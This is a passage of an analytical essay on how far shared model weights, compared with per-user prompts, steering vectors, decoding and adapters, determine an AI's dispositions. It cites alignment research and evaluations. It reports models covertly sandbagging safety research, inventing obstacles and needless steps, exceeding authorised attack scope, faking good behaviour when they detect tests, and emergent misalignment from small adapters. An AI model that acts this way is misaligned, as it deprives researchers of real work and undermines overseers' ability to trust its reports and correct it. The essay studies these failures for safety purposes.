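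A second theorem covers prompts like Ana's. Under further assumptions about how similar the two components are, Wolf and colleagues show that an aligning prompt at the start raises the length of text guaranteed to overcome it, roughly in proportion to the prompt's own length. If Ana doubles her instructions, the additional text needed for that guarantee roughly doubles. But these lengths are upper bounds, and shorter text might also overcome her instructions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee her any particular amount of protection.

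Assuming a mixture adds no restriction, since anyone can split any probability distribution into a better part and a worse part. The assumption about γ is much stronger, because it requires the bad component to stay bad after every possible prompt, including Ana's. If a model is reckless only until someone tells it to be careful, the theorem does not apply to that recklessness. It also doesn't apply if training has removed the bad component altogether, although that would be very hard to confirm.

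The theorem also mainly concerns misuse. It proves that a harmful prompt exists, which matters if somebody is looking for one. In misalignment nobody is looking for one, so the question is whether ordinary work will ever produce a context with the same effect. The most worrying component may then be one with a small β, which writes almost exactly what the well-behaved component would write until some unusual circumstance arises. The formula implies that bringing out such a component takes a long prompt, but if ordinary text barely distinguishes it from the well-behaved component, Ana's instructions will barely suppress it either.

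Wolf and colleagues show that in a conversation, a model's own good replies count as evidence for its good component, so a hostile user has to write more to overcome them than in a single prompt. By the same reasoning, a bad reply should make further bad replies more likely. Early behaviour in a long task, good or bad, is thus somewhat self-sustaining. Ana's instructions have most influence at the beginning, when they can help determine which kind takes hold.

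### Does the influence of a prompt fade?

An ideal Bayesian gives evidence the same weight however long ago it appeared. If Ana's prompt counts 100 to 1 against the misaligned component at the start of a task, it still counts 100 to 1 after a million words, although the later words may outweigh it. A real network may do this less reliably because of how attention works.

Attention layers in a transformer combine information from different places in the text. For each token, a layer divides 100% of the attention among the tokens up to that point, then averages their information according to those shares. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analyses what happens when a prefix is added before the input. Suppose a token gives 60% of its attention to one earlier word and 40% to another. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the shares fall to 30% and 20%,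 but their ratio is still three to two. The prefix can dilute the original result and push it in a fixed direction, but it can't make the second word matter more than the first, whereas retraining the weights can.

Petrov and colleagues conclude from this that a prefix can bring out and combine skills the model already has but cannot teach it a completely new one. They studied prefixes made of trained vectors at every layer, which are more powerful than soft prompts and much more powerful than ordinary text, so the limit also applies to Ana's instructions. Their conclusion agrees with the Bayesian account of novel tasks. A later version of the paper, as quoted by Genewein and colleagues, says only that these methods "may not be able to" learn such tasks.

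The caution seems justified. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that the analysis holds for networks with one or a few layers but not for deep ones, and they report experiments in which prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of large language models. A plausible explanation is that a change in one layer's output alters what the next layer attends to. They attribute the disappointing performance of trained prefixes instead to competition for attention between the prefix and the input. A prefix that is long relative to the input can overwhelm the input's influence, while a relatively short one loses most of its own.

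*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves similar results for ordinary text. If the answer's length grows much faster than the prompt's, the prompt's effect on the average loss per token shrinks towards zero. If the prompt is far longer than the question and answer, the model tends to give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and the same last token. In at least some transformers, prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems.

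Ana's few hundred words at the start of a day-long task resemble the short prompt in these results. The results undermine the idea that a prompt written once has a constant effect, but they don't show that her instructions stop working. Yu and colleagues measure the average effect on a fixed answer, whereas a model writes its answer as it goes, and an instruction that changes the first sentence from "I'll do it" to "I need your permission" may change everything after it. The theorem also doesn't establish how long a task has to be before a commercial model's instructions lose their effect. An app can repeat the instructions at intervals, which uses some space in the context but keeps the prompt from becoming too short.

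Yu and colleagues also ask when success on a set of examples carries over to new ones. If someone tries many prompts and keeps the best, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, their formula requires about 945,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on the examples is within ten percentage points of the true rate. This is a worst-case figure, and Ana would need only about 185 examples if she wrote her prompt first and tested it once. But both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, so they don't cover circumstances unlike any she tested, which is where loss of control may well arise.

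### Where the Bayesian picture is an idealization

The coin networks had a single layer, and all the experiments took less than six hours on one graphics processor. Genewein and colleagues chose this small setting so they could compare the networks with an exact Bayesian answer, which nobody can calculate for a commercial language model. They list several reasons why large models might depart from the Bayesian ideal, including too little data, imperfect training and inputs unlike anything in the training data, but they expect the gap to shrink as models improve.

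The argument for a Bayesian mixture depends on training the model to minimize log loss on a body of text. But developers later adjust the weights with reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, so the model's probabilities no longer simply reflect how often different kinds of text occurred. It may still be useful to describe the result as a mixture, but the training objective no longer guarantees that it behaves like one.

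The prior of 0.001 in the worked example also depends on how the distribution is divided into components. There are many ways to divide it, a different division would give the misaligned component a different prior, and nobody can identify a model's components by inspecting it. The likelihood ratios in the table can simply be multiplied only because the example assumes that the adverse text counts as much after Ana's prompt as it would without it. In practice, her prompt might tell the model to distrust that kind of text, which would make the second factor much smaller than 1,000. The example gets the direction of these effects right and shows why a large reduction can be real and still reversible, but it isn't suitable for estimating an actual risk.

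### If almost anything is reachable

Other theorems suggest that fixed weights may hardly limit what a prompt can do. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a suitable prefix can make a fixed transformer approximate a very wide class of functions, and bounds how long the prefix must be. The same team had found limits on prefixes a year earlier. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that prompting is Turing-complete, in the sense that there is one finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

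This could undermine premise 1. A general-purpose computer can run any program, so it would be odd to blame the processor for what a particular program does. If a language model were like that, Ana's and Ben's prompts would be separate programs, and it would make little sense to say that they shared a disposition.

But these theorems are about what some transformer can do, and they don't show that the models people use are so flexible. As Yu and colleagues point out, the results rely either on soft prompts or on transformers that the researchers built for the purpose. Hard prompts, which are made of ordinary tokens, can select far fewer behaviors. In a language with ten tokens, there are ten billion ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question. Petrov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single soft token can select any of these in a specially built network, whereas a single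 ordinary token can select at most ten, because there are only ten possible prompts. Yu and colleagues prove a more general limit. For some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers, to within a given loss, with hard prompts of reasonable length (formally, polynomial in the length of the answers).

A soft prompt is a small trained object, much closer to an adapter than to a paragraph of instructions. Genewein and colleagues tuned soft prompts that got an untrained transformer, with random weights, to predict sequences from the two-coin mixture and from coins of random bias almost optimally, although its performance fell off quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. The knowledge of coins came from the tuning, which used 256,000 sequences, and not from the random weights. The definition of capability given earlier excludes setups that supply the solution,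 and a definition of disposition needs a similar restriction, because if a prompt has to spell out a harmful plan in detail before a model will carry it out, most of the harm comes from the prompt.

Even if ordinary text could elicit almost every behaviour, models would still differ in how easily it could do so. One model might start to hide its mistakes after an afternoon of routine accounting, while another might do so only after 10,000 words of bizarre and carefully chosen text. Both can be led to hide mistakes, but only the first is dangerous to an ordinary user. In the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, the length of the prompt depends on α and β, which are properties of the trained model. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, training determines both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio of every text.

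The defensible version of premise 1 is therefore the earlier point about second-order dispositions, that the weights fix which contexts lead to which behaviours, and how often. The wording "the weights fix what is reachable" is probably false if it means that prompts can never add anything, and it rules out almost nothing if almost everything is reachable.

If universality makes every behaviour reachable, there might be some text that would make Ana's assistant safe in every situation. However, Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best hard prompt for a given task is NP-hard, so it is at least as difficult as the verification problem described earlier. This is so even when the task comes with a list of correct answers, which Ana does not have for situations that have not yet arisen.

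## Steering, guided decoding and per-user adapters

A provider could offer Ana stronger settings than a system prompt. Engineers can alter the signals inside the network while it runs, rescore its answers before she sees them, or train a small set of extra weights for her alone.

### Building a steering vector

Steering starts from a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The engineer looks for a pattern in them that goes with a trait. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe a procedure that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. The engineer writes five pairs of opposite system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other discouraging it, and puts 20 questions to the model under each prompt. That gives 200 answers. The engineer then averages the activations h at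 one layer over each half of the answers and subtracts:

v = (mean of h with the trait) − (mean of h without the trait)

Chen and colleagues call v a persona vector. To steer the model, software adds a multiple of it at that layer while the model writes:

h′ = h + m · v

A positive strength m strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) in malicious answers and (1, 2) in harmless ones. Then v is the difference, (2, −1), and steering with m = −0.5 turns an activation of (2, 2) into (1, 2.5). The same arithmetic applies to real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

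A vector made this way comes from the model's own activations, so it can only pick out a distinction that the network already makes. To find when such distinctions appear, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors at 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights. A usable "evil" vector existed after about 0.22% of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The developer later trained the model to be helpful and harmless. This made the evil persona harder to bring out, but vectors from early stages still steered the finished model. The finding covers four traits and two fairly small models, and one of the traits, humour, had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. It suggests that if Ana and Ben each had a slider for malice, both would be moving the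 model along a direction in the weights they share.

### Steering changes the prior

On the mixture account, a prompt is evidence that makes some components of the model more probable than others. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering works on the other factor in Bayes' rule, the prior odds. In slightly simplified notation, their model of a trait is

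log odds of the trait = ℓ₀ + a · m + g · N^q

Here ℓ₀ is the logarithm of the prior odds, m is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples in the context that display the trait. The constants a and g measure how strongly the model responds to steering and to examples. The exponent q is below one because each additional example has less effect than the one before.

To test this, the researchers used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a statement is something the model would say. Three sets described psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personalities, and two described forms of moral nihilism. They put up to 128 in-character answers in the context, steered the model at various strengths, and recorded the probability that its next answer would also be in character. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B, with further tests on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.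 The formula's predictions for data left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over the five sets.

Because the terms add as log-odds, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, and behaviour can change suddenly. In an invented example, ℓ₀ = −6, g = 1 and q = 0.5, and Ana's steering contributes a · m = −3, which divides the odds of the trait by about 20.

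| Examples of the trait in the context | Probability without steering | Probability with Ana's steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 36 | 50% | 5% |
| 64 | 88% | 27% |
| 81 | 95% | 50% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 95% |

Without steering, the model mostly refuses the role at 16 examples and mostly plays it at 64. Ana's steering moves the tipping point from 36 examples to 81. Bigelow and colleagues also predicted where the tipping points would fall, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual values.

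A steering vector can change the prior odds for one user while the weights stay fixed, so training is not the only way to set them. This is a point against premise 1. The change applies equally to whatever text comes later, which is useful and may not be true of a prompt. But the odds never reach zero, and enough adverse text can still outweigh the vector.

The correlation of 0.98 shows that the formula can predict behaviour at steering strengths between those already measured, but not that it would predict an unfamiliar trait, because the researchers fitted its constants to average behaviour and held out only some steering strengths. The straight-line effect of m held only within a limited range. Steering usually worked in just one layer or a few, and it had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini. All the main tests used yes-or-no answers about personality, which are very different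 from an agent's decision about whether to copy a database. Bigelow and colleagues also point out that steering can't change a model's belief in a concept the model doesn't represent, so Ana would have no vector to subtract if nothing in the network corresponded to "resists correction once it has the power to".

### Side effects

Strong steering damages the text, so a worried user who sets a large negative m can end up with incoherent answers. Izawa and colleagues found that answers became incoherent when they pushed a model hard towards a trait, and also, though less abruptly, when they pushed it hard away from one. The damage mostly didn't show in scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, which changed by no more than 0.5% for all but one of the traits, even at strengths that made the writing incoherent. Adding the vector to only three attention heads, which are small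 components within one layer, did much less damage.

Milder steering also has unintended effects. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models on 11 sets of questions, including sets on whether the model would accept being changed and whether it would coordinate with copies of itself. They compared steered and unsteered answers on 15 features of writing, such as formality and use of evidence, and found statistically significant unintended changes in 424 of the 495 comparisons (86%). Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the tests of that feature and more contradictory in 91%. Adding a second steering vector aimed at the affected feature restored it in about 78% of cases, and the intended behaviour survived in about 93%. However, the researchers tried this remedy only where steering had pushed a feature from one extreme to the other,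 and another language model did most of the scoring.

An assistant that Ana has steered towards caution may therefore also explain itself less clearly, which makes it harder for her to supervise.

### When steering and prompting coincide

In the formula, a negative a · m and a restraining prompt both lower the log odds. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, October 2026) gives a mathematical result showing a similar likeness inside the network. It compares the effect on an attention head of adding a token to the prompt with that of adding a vector to the activations of a token already there. The vector changes both how much attention the existing token receives and what information it contributes. Under stated conditions, some vector gives the existing token exactly the same effect as the existing and added tokens combined.

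Zhu and Zhu's proof covers attention at one layer and holds the surrounding activations fixed, and they don't claim that steering and prompting are equivalent for a whole model. The right steering vector also depends on the context, and the match between steering and prompting gets worse as later activations move away from those the vector was built for. The match is also harder to preserve with longer prompts.

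Zhu and Zhu also tried steering only the last token of the prompt, or a few tokens starting there. In four models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general ability. In one example, the model wrote "Sorry" after a single steered token and went on to refuse a request for drug synthesis instructions. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect persists in the model's internal state or the model is following on from the words it has already written. If it is following on from those words, brief steering is close to choosing how an answer begins, and it could be outweighed during a day-long task, just as a prompt can. Steering every token would avoid this but cause more side effects.

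### Reweighting the answers

Guided decoding rescores the network's candidate answers. If r_u(x, y) is a score for how well answer y to request x suits user u, the ideal version is

p_u(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r_u(x, y) / b) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, write b as λ and explain where the formula comes from. It gives the best trade-off between a high average score and staying close to the original model, and b sets the price of moving away from it. With a small b, the user's scores count for more.

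Suppose that y is an answer that would copy a company's customer database to an outside server, and that the base model gives it a probability of 0.0001. Ana's score for y is −5b, and every other answer scores zero. Her score multiplies the probability of y by exp(−5), or about 0.0067, which reduces it to about 0.0000007. (Z is close enough to one to ignore here.) On average, a million such requests from Ben would lead to about 100 copied databases, while a million from users with Ana's settings would lead to fewer than one.

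No finite penalty brings the probability to zero, but a penalty of about 18b would bring it down to one in a trillion. A hard filter, which discards every answer it recognizes as harmful, does reach zero for those answers. Both methods depend on recognizing the harmful answers. If the scoring program misses one in a hundred of the ways in which the model might copy the database, the hard filter leaves a probability of 0.000001, and the penalty of 5b leaves about 0.0000017. A larger penalty would help very little, and only a better scoring program could reduce the remaining probability.

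Harmful output is hardest to recognise in the cases where loss of control is most worrying. If a model hides a flaw well in working code, that code may score the same as good code, and a series of commands may do harm even though each one looks routine. Entesari and colleagues also warn that optimising hard for an imperfect score can favour answers that exploit the score over better ones.

The formula still includes p(y | x) throughout. Ana's probabilities are Ben's multiplied by factors that depend on her scores, and if she switches the scoring off, the probability returns to 0.0001.

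### Extra weights for one user

Adapters are different because they add weights. The most common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a large matrix W of the original weights frozen and trains two thin matrices beside it. Where the network would have computed Wx from an input x, it now computes

Wx + B(Ax)

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67,108,864 numbers. In a rank-16 adapter, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, so together they hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% as many as W. A rank-1 adapter would hold 16,384, or 0.024%.

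A rank-1 adapter acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on the context. Its matrix A is a single row, which measures how much of some pattern the input contains. Its matrix B is a single column, which the network adds to the output in proportion to that measurement. The adapter could therefore have almost no effect in most conversations and a large effect in a few.

Such a small change can cause emergent misalignment, the broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues found in models trained on insecure code. After training on 6,000 insecure answers, their GPT-4o argued for enslaving humans. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the misalignment by training models on wrong advice in eight fields. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing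 a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Researchers have since obtained the effect with adapters alone. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters for four open models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They asked each model eight unrelated questions, 30 times each, and between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. At most 0.42% were misaligned when the adapters were trained on good advice in the same fields. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with 14 billion frozen weights by training a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice.

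This is probably because the adapter doesn't have to teach the model to be malicious. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and found one they call a "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned versions away from it suppressed such answers. By steering one feature, Vetter and colleagues got misaligned answers 62% of the time from a model trained on good advice, a higher rate than any of their harmful adapters achieved. Steering randomly chosen features had almost no effect. If the weights already contain such a feature, a few thousand numbers are enough to push the model towards it.

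The outcome also depends on the shared weights. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misalignment is broad but varies from question to question, and that a model's activations before the narrow training help predict how well aligned its individual answers will be afterwards.

This evidence does not show that an adapter trained on Ana's old e-mails would make her assistant malicious. Other language models generated most of the harmful training data. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably produce the effect. Rao and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on superficial features of the data and did not show up clearly on a standard test of harmful requests.

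Luo and colleagues warn of a more ordinary risk, that personal training weakens a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat, both long superseded. Training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made the models comply with most harmful requests. Popular, harmless training sets also weakened the safeguards, though by less. The fine-tuning did not cover the specific tasks that the models then agreed to do, and the researchers concluded that it had mostly uncovered existing behaviour.

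### Which settings change a disposition?

Guided decoding blocks some effects of the model's dispositions but leaves the dispositions themselves common to all users. Steering is less clear-cut. With Ana's vector switched on, her assistant responds differently from Ben's to the same text, so in an ordinary sense it has a different disposition. But, as with prompts, the shared weights determine what her vector does, so both assistants still have the same second-order disposition to acquire that disposition when the vector is applied.

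One could say the same of adapters, since the original weights also help determine what an adapter does. But applying that argument to adapters of any rank would make premise 1 empty. An adapter of rank 8,192 could replace the matrix W with any other matrix of the same size, and a user with such adapters throughout the network would have a different model.

It is better to distinguish these methods by where the added numbers come from. A persona vector is an average of the model's own activations, whereas training an adapter can add information that the model never had. The distinction is not always clear. Entesari and colleagues choose steering vectors by trial and error to raise a score, which is already a kind of training, and a rank-1 adapter may do little more than strengthen an existing persona. But premise 1 as stated is false for adapters in general, because they can give one user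 a model with different dispositions.

### Could an adapter make a misaligned model safe?

Suppose the shared weights are misaligned and Ana's provider trains an adapter to correct this for her. Some experiments suggest the correction could work. Wang and colleagues used only 200 harmless examples to restore alignment in a model that had learned to write insecure code. In one of Vetter and colleagues' models, steering against a single feature cut misaligned answers to about 1%.

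These repairs may be fragile. Rao and colleagues also saw a misaligned model recover after only about 40 examples, but the effect largely disappeared once they gave the safe and risky training answers similar lengths. Vetter and colleagues found that, in two of their models, the features that best produced misalignment did not reliably remove it. Even if only 1% of answers were misaligned, that would be 10,000 in a million.

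A deeper difficulty is that the researchers in all these cases had recently caused the misalignment themselves and could bring it out with a handful of questions, so they knew what to repair and could check whether the repair had worked. The date-triggered models in *Sleeper Agents*, whose hidden behaviour could survive safety training, are a better comparison for misalignment that has not yet appeared in a model's behaviour. An adapter trained on the same examples as that safety training can make only some of the changes that full training can. It might remove the behaviour if its makers knew the trigger, but the developer could then use the same knowledge to correct the shared weights for everybody.

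So an adapter could make a misaligned model safer for Ana, and perhaps safe, in behaviour that somebody can already provoke and measure. Nobody could assure her about its other behaviour, and the adapter itself would need testing. To show with 95% confidence that harmful acts occur in fewer than one in a million tasks, a developer needs about three million tasks without an incident. If users share the same weights, those results apply to all of them. A million personal adapters would create a million slightly different networks, and each could have lost some of the safety that the developer measured in the original.

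## What tests of recent models show about weights and settings

Most of the evidence so far comes from theorems, small networks and models that researchers had deliberately altered. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have also published rates of misbehaviour for commercial models like those Ana and Ben use. In this section, m(θ, s) is the share of test runs in which a model with weights θ misbehaves under settings s. Some tests measure the effect of training by changing θ with s fixed, while others measure what a user could achieve alone by changing s with θ fixed. A few tests change both, which can show whether the same setting works differently on different models.

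### New weights, same settings

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the models o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. They taught the models to read a short set of rules and reason about it before acting, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and another requires the model to assume that something breaks the rules if it is unsure. The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built to differ from the training tasks. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

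That is roughly a thirtyfold drop, in situations the training had not covered. Some serious failures remained. Apollo Research describes runs in which a model acted covertly without considering the rules, and others in which it considered them and acted covertly anyway.

In conversations that resembled ordinary use, the same kind of training only about halved the rate of deception, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this rate differently, so the two reductions are not strictly comparable, but some of the thirtyfold drop may reflect better recognition of tests. Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, and the training made them notice more often. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted them. OpenAI also points out that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same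 from outside as one that has learned to hide it.

A user could exploit test awareness. Ana could tell her assistant in her instructions that it is always being tested, and it might well behave better, but only as long as nothing in its work suggested otherwise.

Newer models show larger differences. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company's servers during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI also compared models on computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, using the same software for each. Sol's rate of misbehaviour was 22.0% and Astra's was 2.4%, while three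 Anthropic models scored between 9.5% and 18.3%.

OpenAI reported these figures for its own product at launch. They come from a testing setup, and OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may give slightly different results because its system prompts and tools are different. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it also aimed to study the models themselves rather than the products built on them, and warned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT. But running a model through a developer connection with no added instructions or filters is also a choice of settings.

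### New instructions, same weights

The clearest test of a setting comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra, in simulations, attacked targets outside the scope of its task more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity, and the models could not reach any real system.

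AISI then told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. Astra completed an attack in 4 of 49 runs (8%), down from 26 of 50 (52%) under the earlier instructions, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The 52% is higher than the overall figure of 29.2%, presumably because this comparison used only some of the test conditions. With about 50 runs per version, the true rates could be roughly 38% to 65% before the change and 3% to 19% after it. These ranges do not overlap, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

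The new wording cut the odds of an attack by a factor of about 12, from 26:24 to 4:45. Going from Sol's weights to Astra's had raised the odds by a factor of about six. The test conditions were not identical, but in this simulation a clearer instruction seems to have made more difference than the change of model. This result counts against the view that settings affect only a model's style. If Ana were running a security test, it would be worth her while to state the scope precisely.

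It would still leave about one run in twelve, even when the instructions excluded exactly what Astra did. AISI also knew from earlier incidents what to rule out, and Ana would not. AISI describes how to spot failures that no previous model has produced as an urgent and open technical question.

The 29.2% also depends partly on how AISI's software replied to Astra. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and the software automatically replied that it should use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

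### Is Astra more misaligned than Sol?

Sol did far worse than Astra on OpenAI's scope test, but Astra did worse than Sol on AISI's. Other comparisons favour Astra by smaller margins. OpenAI ran both models on 54,218 simulated coding tasks and flagged the more serious kinds of misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a simulated research task from Apollo Research in which the models sometimes falsified data labels.

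| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorized target (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Serious flags per simulated coding task (Socket) | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| Falsifying data labels (*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*) | 0.36% | 0.17% |
| Completing an out-of-scope attack (Help Net Security) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

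One possible explanation is that OpenAI fixed the particular behaviour that had embarrassed it. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the July incident, said he did not find such falls to nearly zero encouraging. In remarks quoted by Transformer, a publication about AI, he compares them to "whack-a-mole", in which a developer suppresses specific problems while the drives behind them remain. According to the LessWrong post, the largest improvements came in tests resembling the July incident, whereas Astra's advantage in more realistic work was only two- or threefold. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its technical safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to clarify how the scope test related to training and to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

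Skill may explain part of the reversal. AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, and Astra is better at hacking than Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 78.5%. Astra would probably have completed more attacks even if both models had tried equally often. But AISI also found that Astra's unsanctioned activity was more frequent in general, and greater skill cannot explain why Astra never overstepped in OpenAI's test.

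Test awareness could distort both results. According to the LessWrong post, Astra reasoned in writing about how it would be graded in at least half of its runs on OpenAI's scope test, which may have led it to behave well. But such reasoning does not guarantee good behaviour, since Sol reasoned about grading in nearly all of its runs and still went beyond the target about half the time. The post suggests that Astra may also notice tests without writing it down. This is hard to check because Astra has unusual control over its written reasoning. Financial Express reports that when asked to alter that reasoning in a specified way, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

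Even if every figure in the table were exact, no single number could say how misaligned each model is. An average would depend on how often each kind of situation arises. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all situations resemble one of the two scope tests and that a share p resembles AISI's. Astra then has the higher average rate only if

29.2p > 6.3p + 48(1 − p)

which holds when p is above about 0.68. Somebody who gives the model tasks like those in OpenAI's test would be safer with Astra, and somebody whose tasks are like AISI's would be safer with Sol.

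This fits the earlier reading of premise 1, in which Ana and Ben share the whole function m(θ, ·) rather than a single rate. A new model can raise that function at some points and lower it at others, and testers have measured it at only a few.

### An instruction to be careful

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published a report on a failure it calls covert underperformance. When researchers asked GPT-6 Astra for help with AI safety research, it sometimes did less than it could without telling them. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, dates the discovery to August 20. Staff had noticed Astra adding unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. A project on whether models sabotage people's work made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

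OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks from the same code. The tasks in each pair differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, which presented one task as AI safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI then scored the models' work against a hidden checklist. Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capability research. Sol showed essentially no gap.

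OpenAI also varied the weights and the instructions.

| Weights | Instructions | Gap between the two kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | Standard | About 0 points |
| Astra, early in reinforcement learning | Standard | About 0 points |
| Astra, final version | Standard | 6 points |
| Astra, final version | With an added instruction to be careful | About 9 points |
| Astra, with the effect of one training dataset subtracted | Standard | About 0 points |

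The last row needs some explanation. Training on a dataset moves the weights from θ_before to θ_after. OpenAI subtracted that movement from the finished model, which gives

θ_new = θ_final − (θ_after − θ_before)

The modified model completed more of the safety tasks, and the gap disappeared. OpenAI had already found that training on this dataset made a model more likely to invent restrictions on its permissions or to stop work for safety reasons. But further experiments did not establish that the dataset alone explains Astra's behaviour, and subtracting weights is not a normal part of training, so the cause remains uncertain. OpenAI also found that one of the automatic graders used in reinforcement learning sometimes gave better marks for quietly withholding help than for openly refusing or for doing the whole task, but could not say whether this grader was responsible.

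The gap grew during training and disappeared after the subtraction, which suggests that it comes from the weights. But the instruction to be careful, which is a setting, widened the gap by about half. Ana might well write an instruction like that, and if she used Astra for safety research, it could make Astra less useful and less honest about what it had left undone.

The table has no result for Sol with the instruction to be careful, because IT之家 does not report one. If Sol had still shown no gap, the instruction would only amplify something specific to Astra's weights, whereas a gap of three points would mean that the instruction itself affects both models. The first seems more likely, since nothing in an instruction to be careful calls for a model to conceal how much it has done, but only a test could show which is right.

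A provider could in principle load the subtraction for a single user, like a very large adapter, but it would have the same limits as any other corrective adapter.

### Why did Astra hold back?

OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is excessive caution. Safety researchers often do things that look dangerous, such as training a model to evade a monitor in order to build a better one. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as suggesting that the model treats these tasks as "sketchy" but avoids openly refusing them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, similarly thinks that safety research resembles the requests models have learned to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger a refusal.

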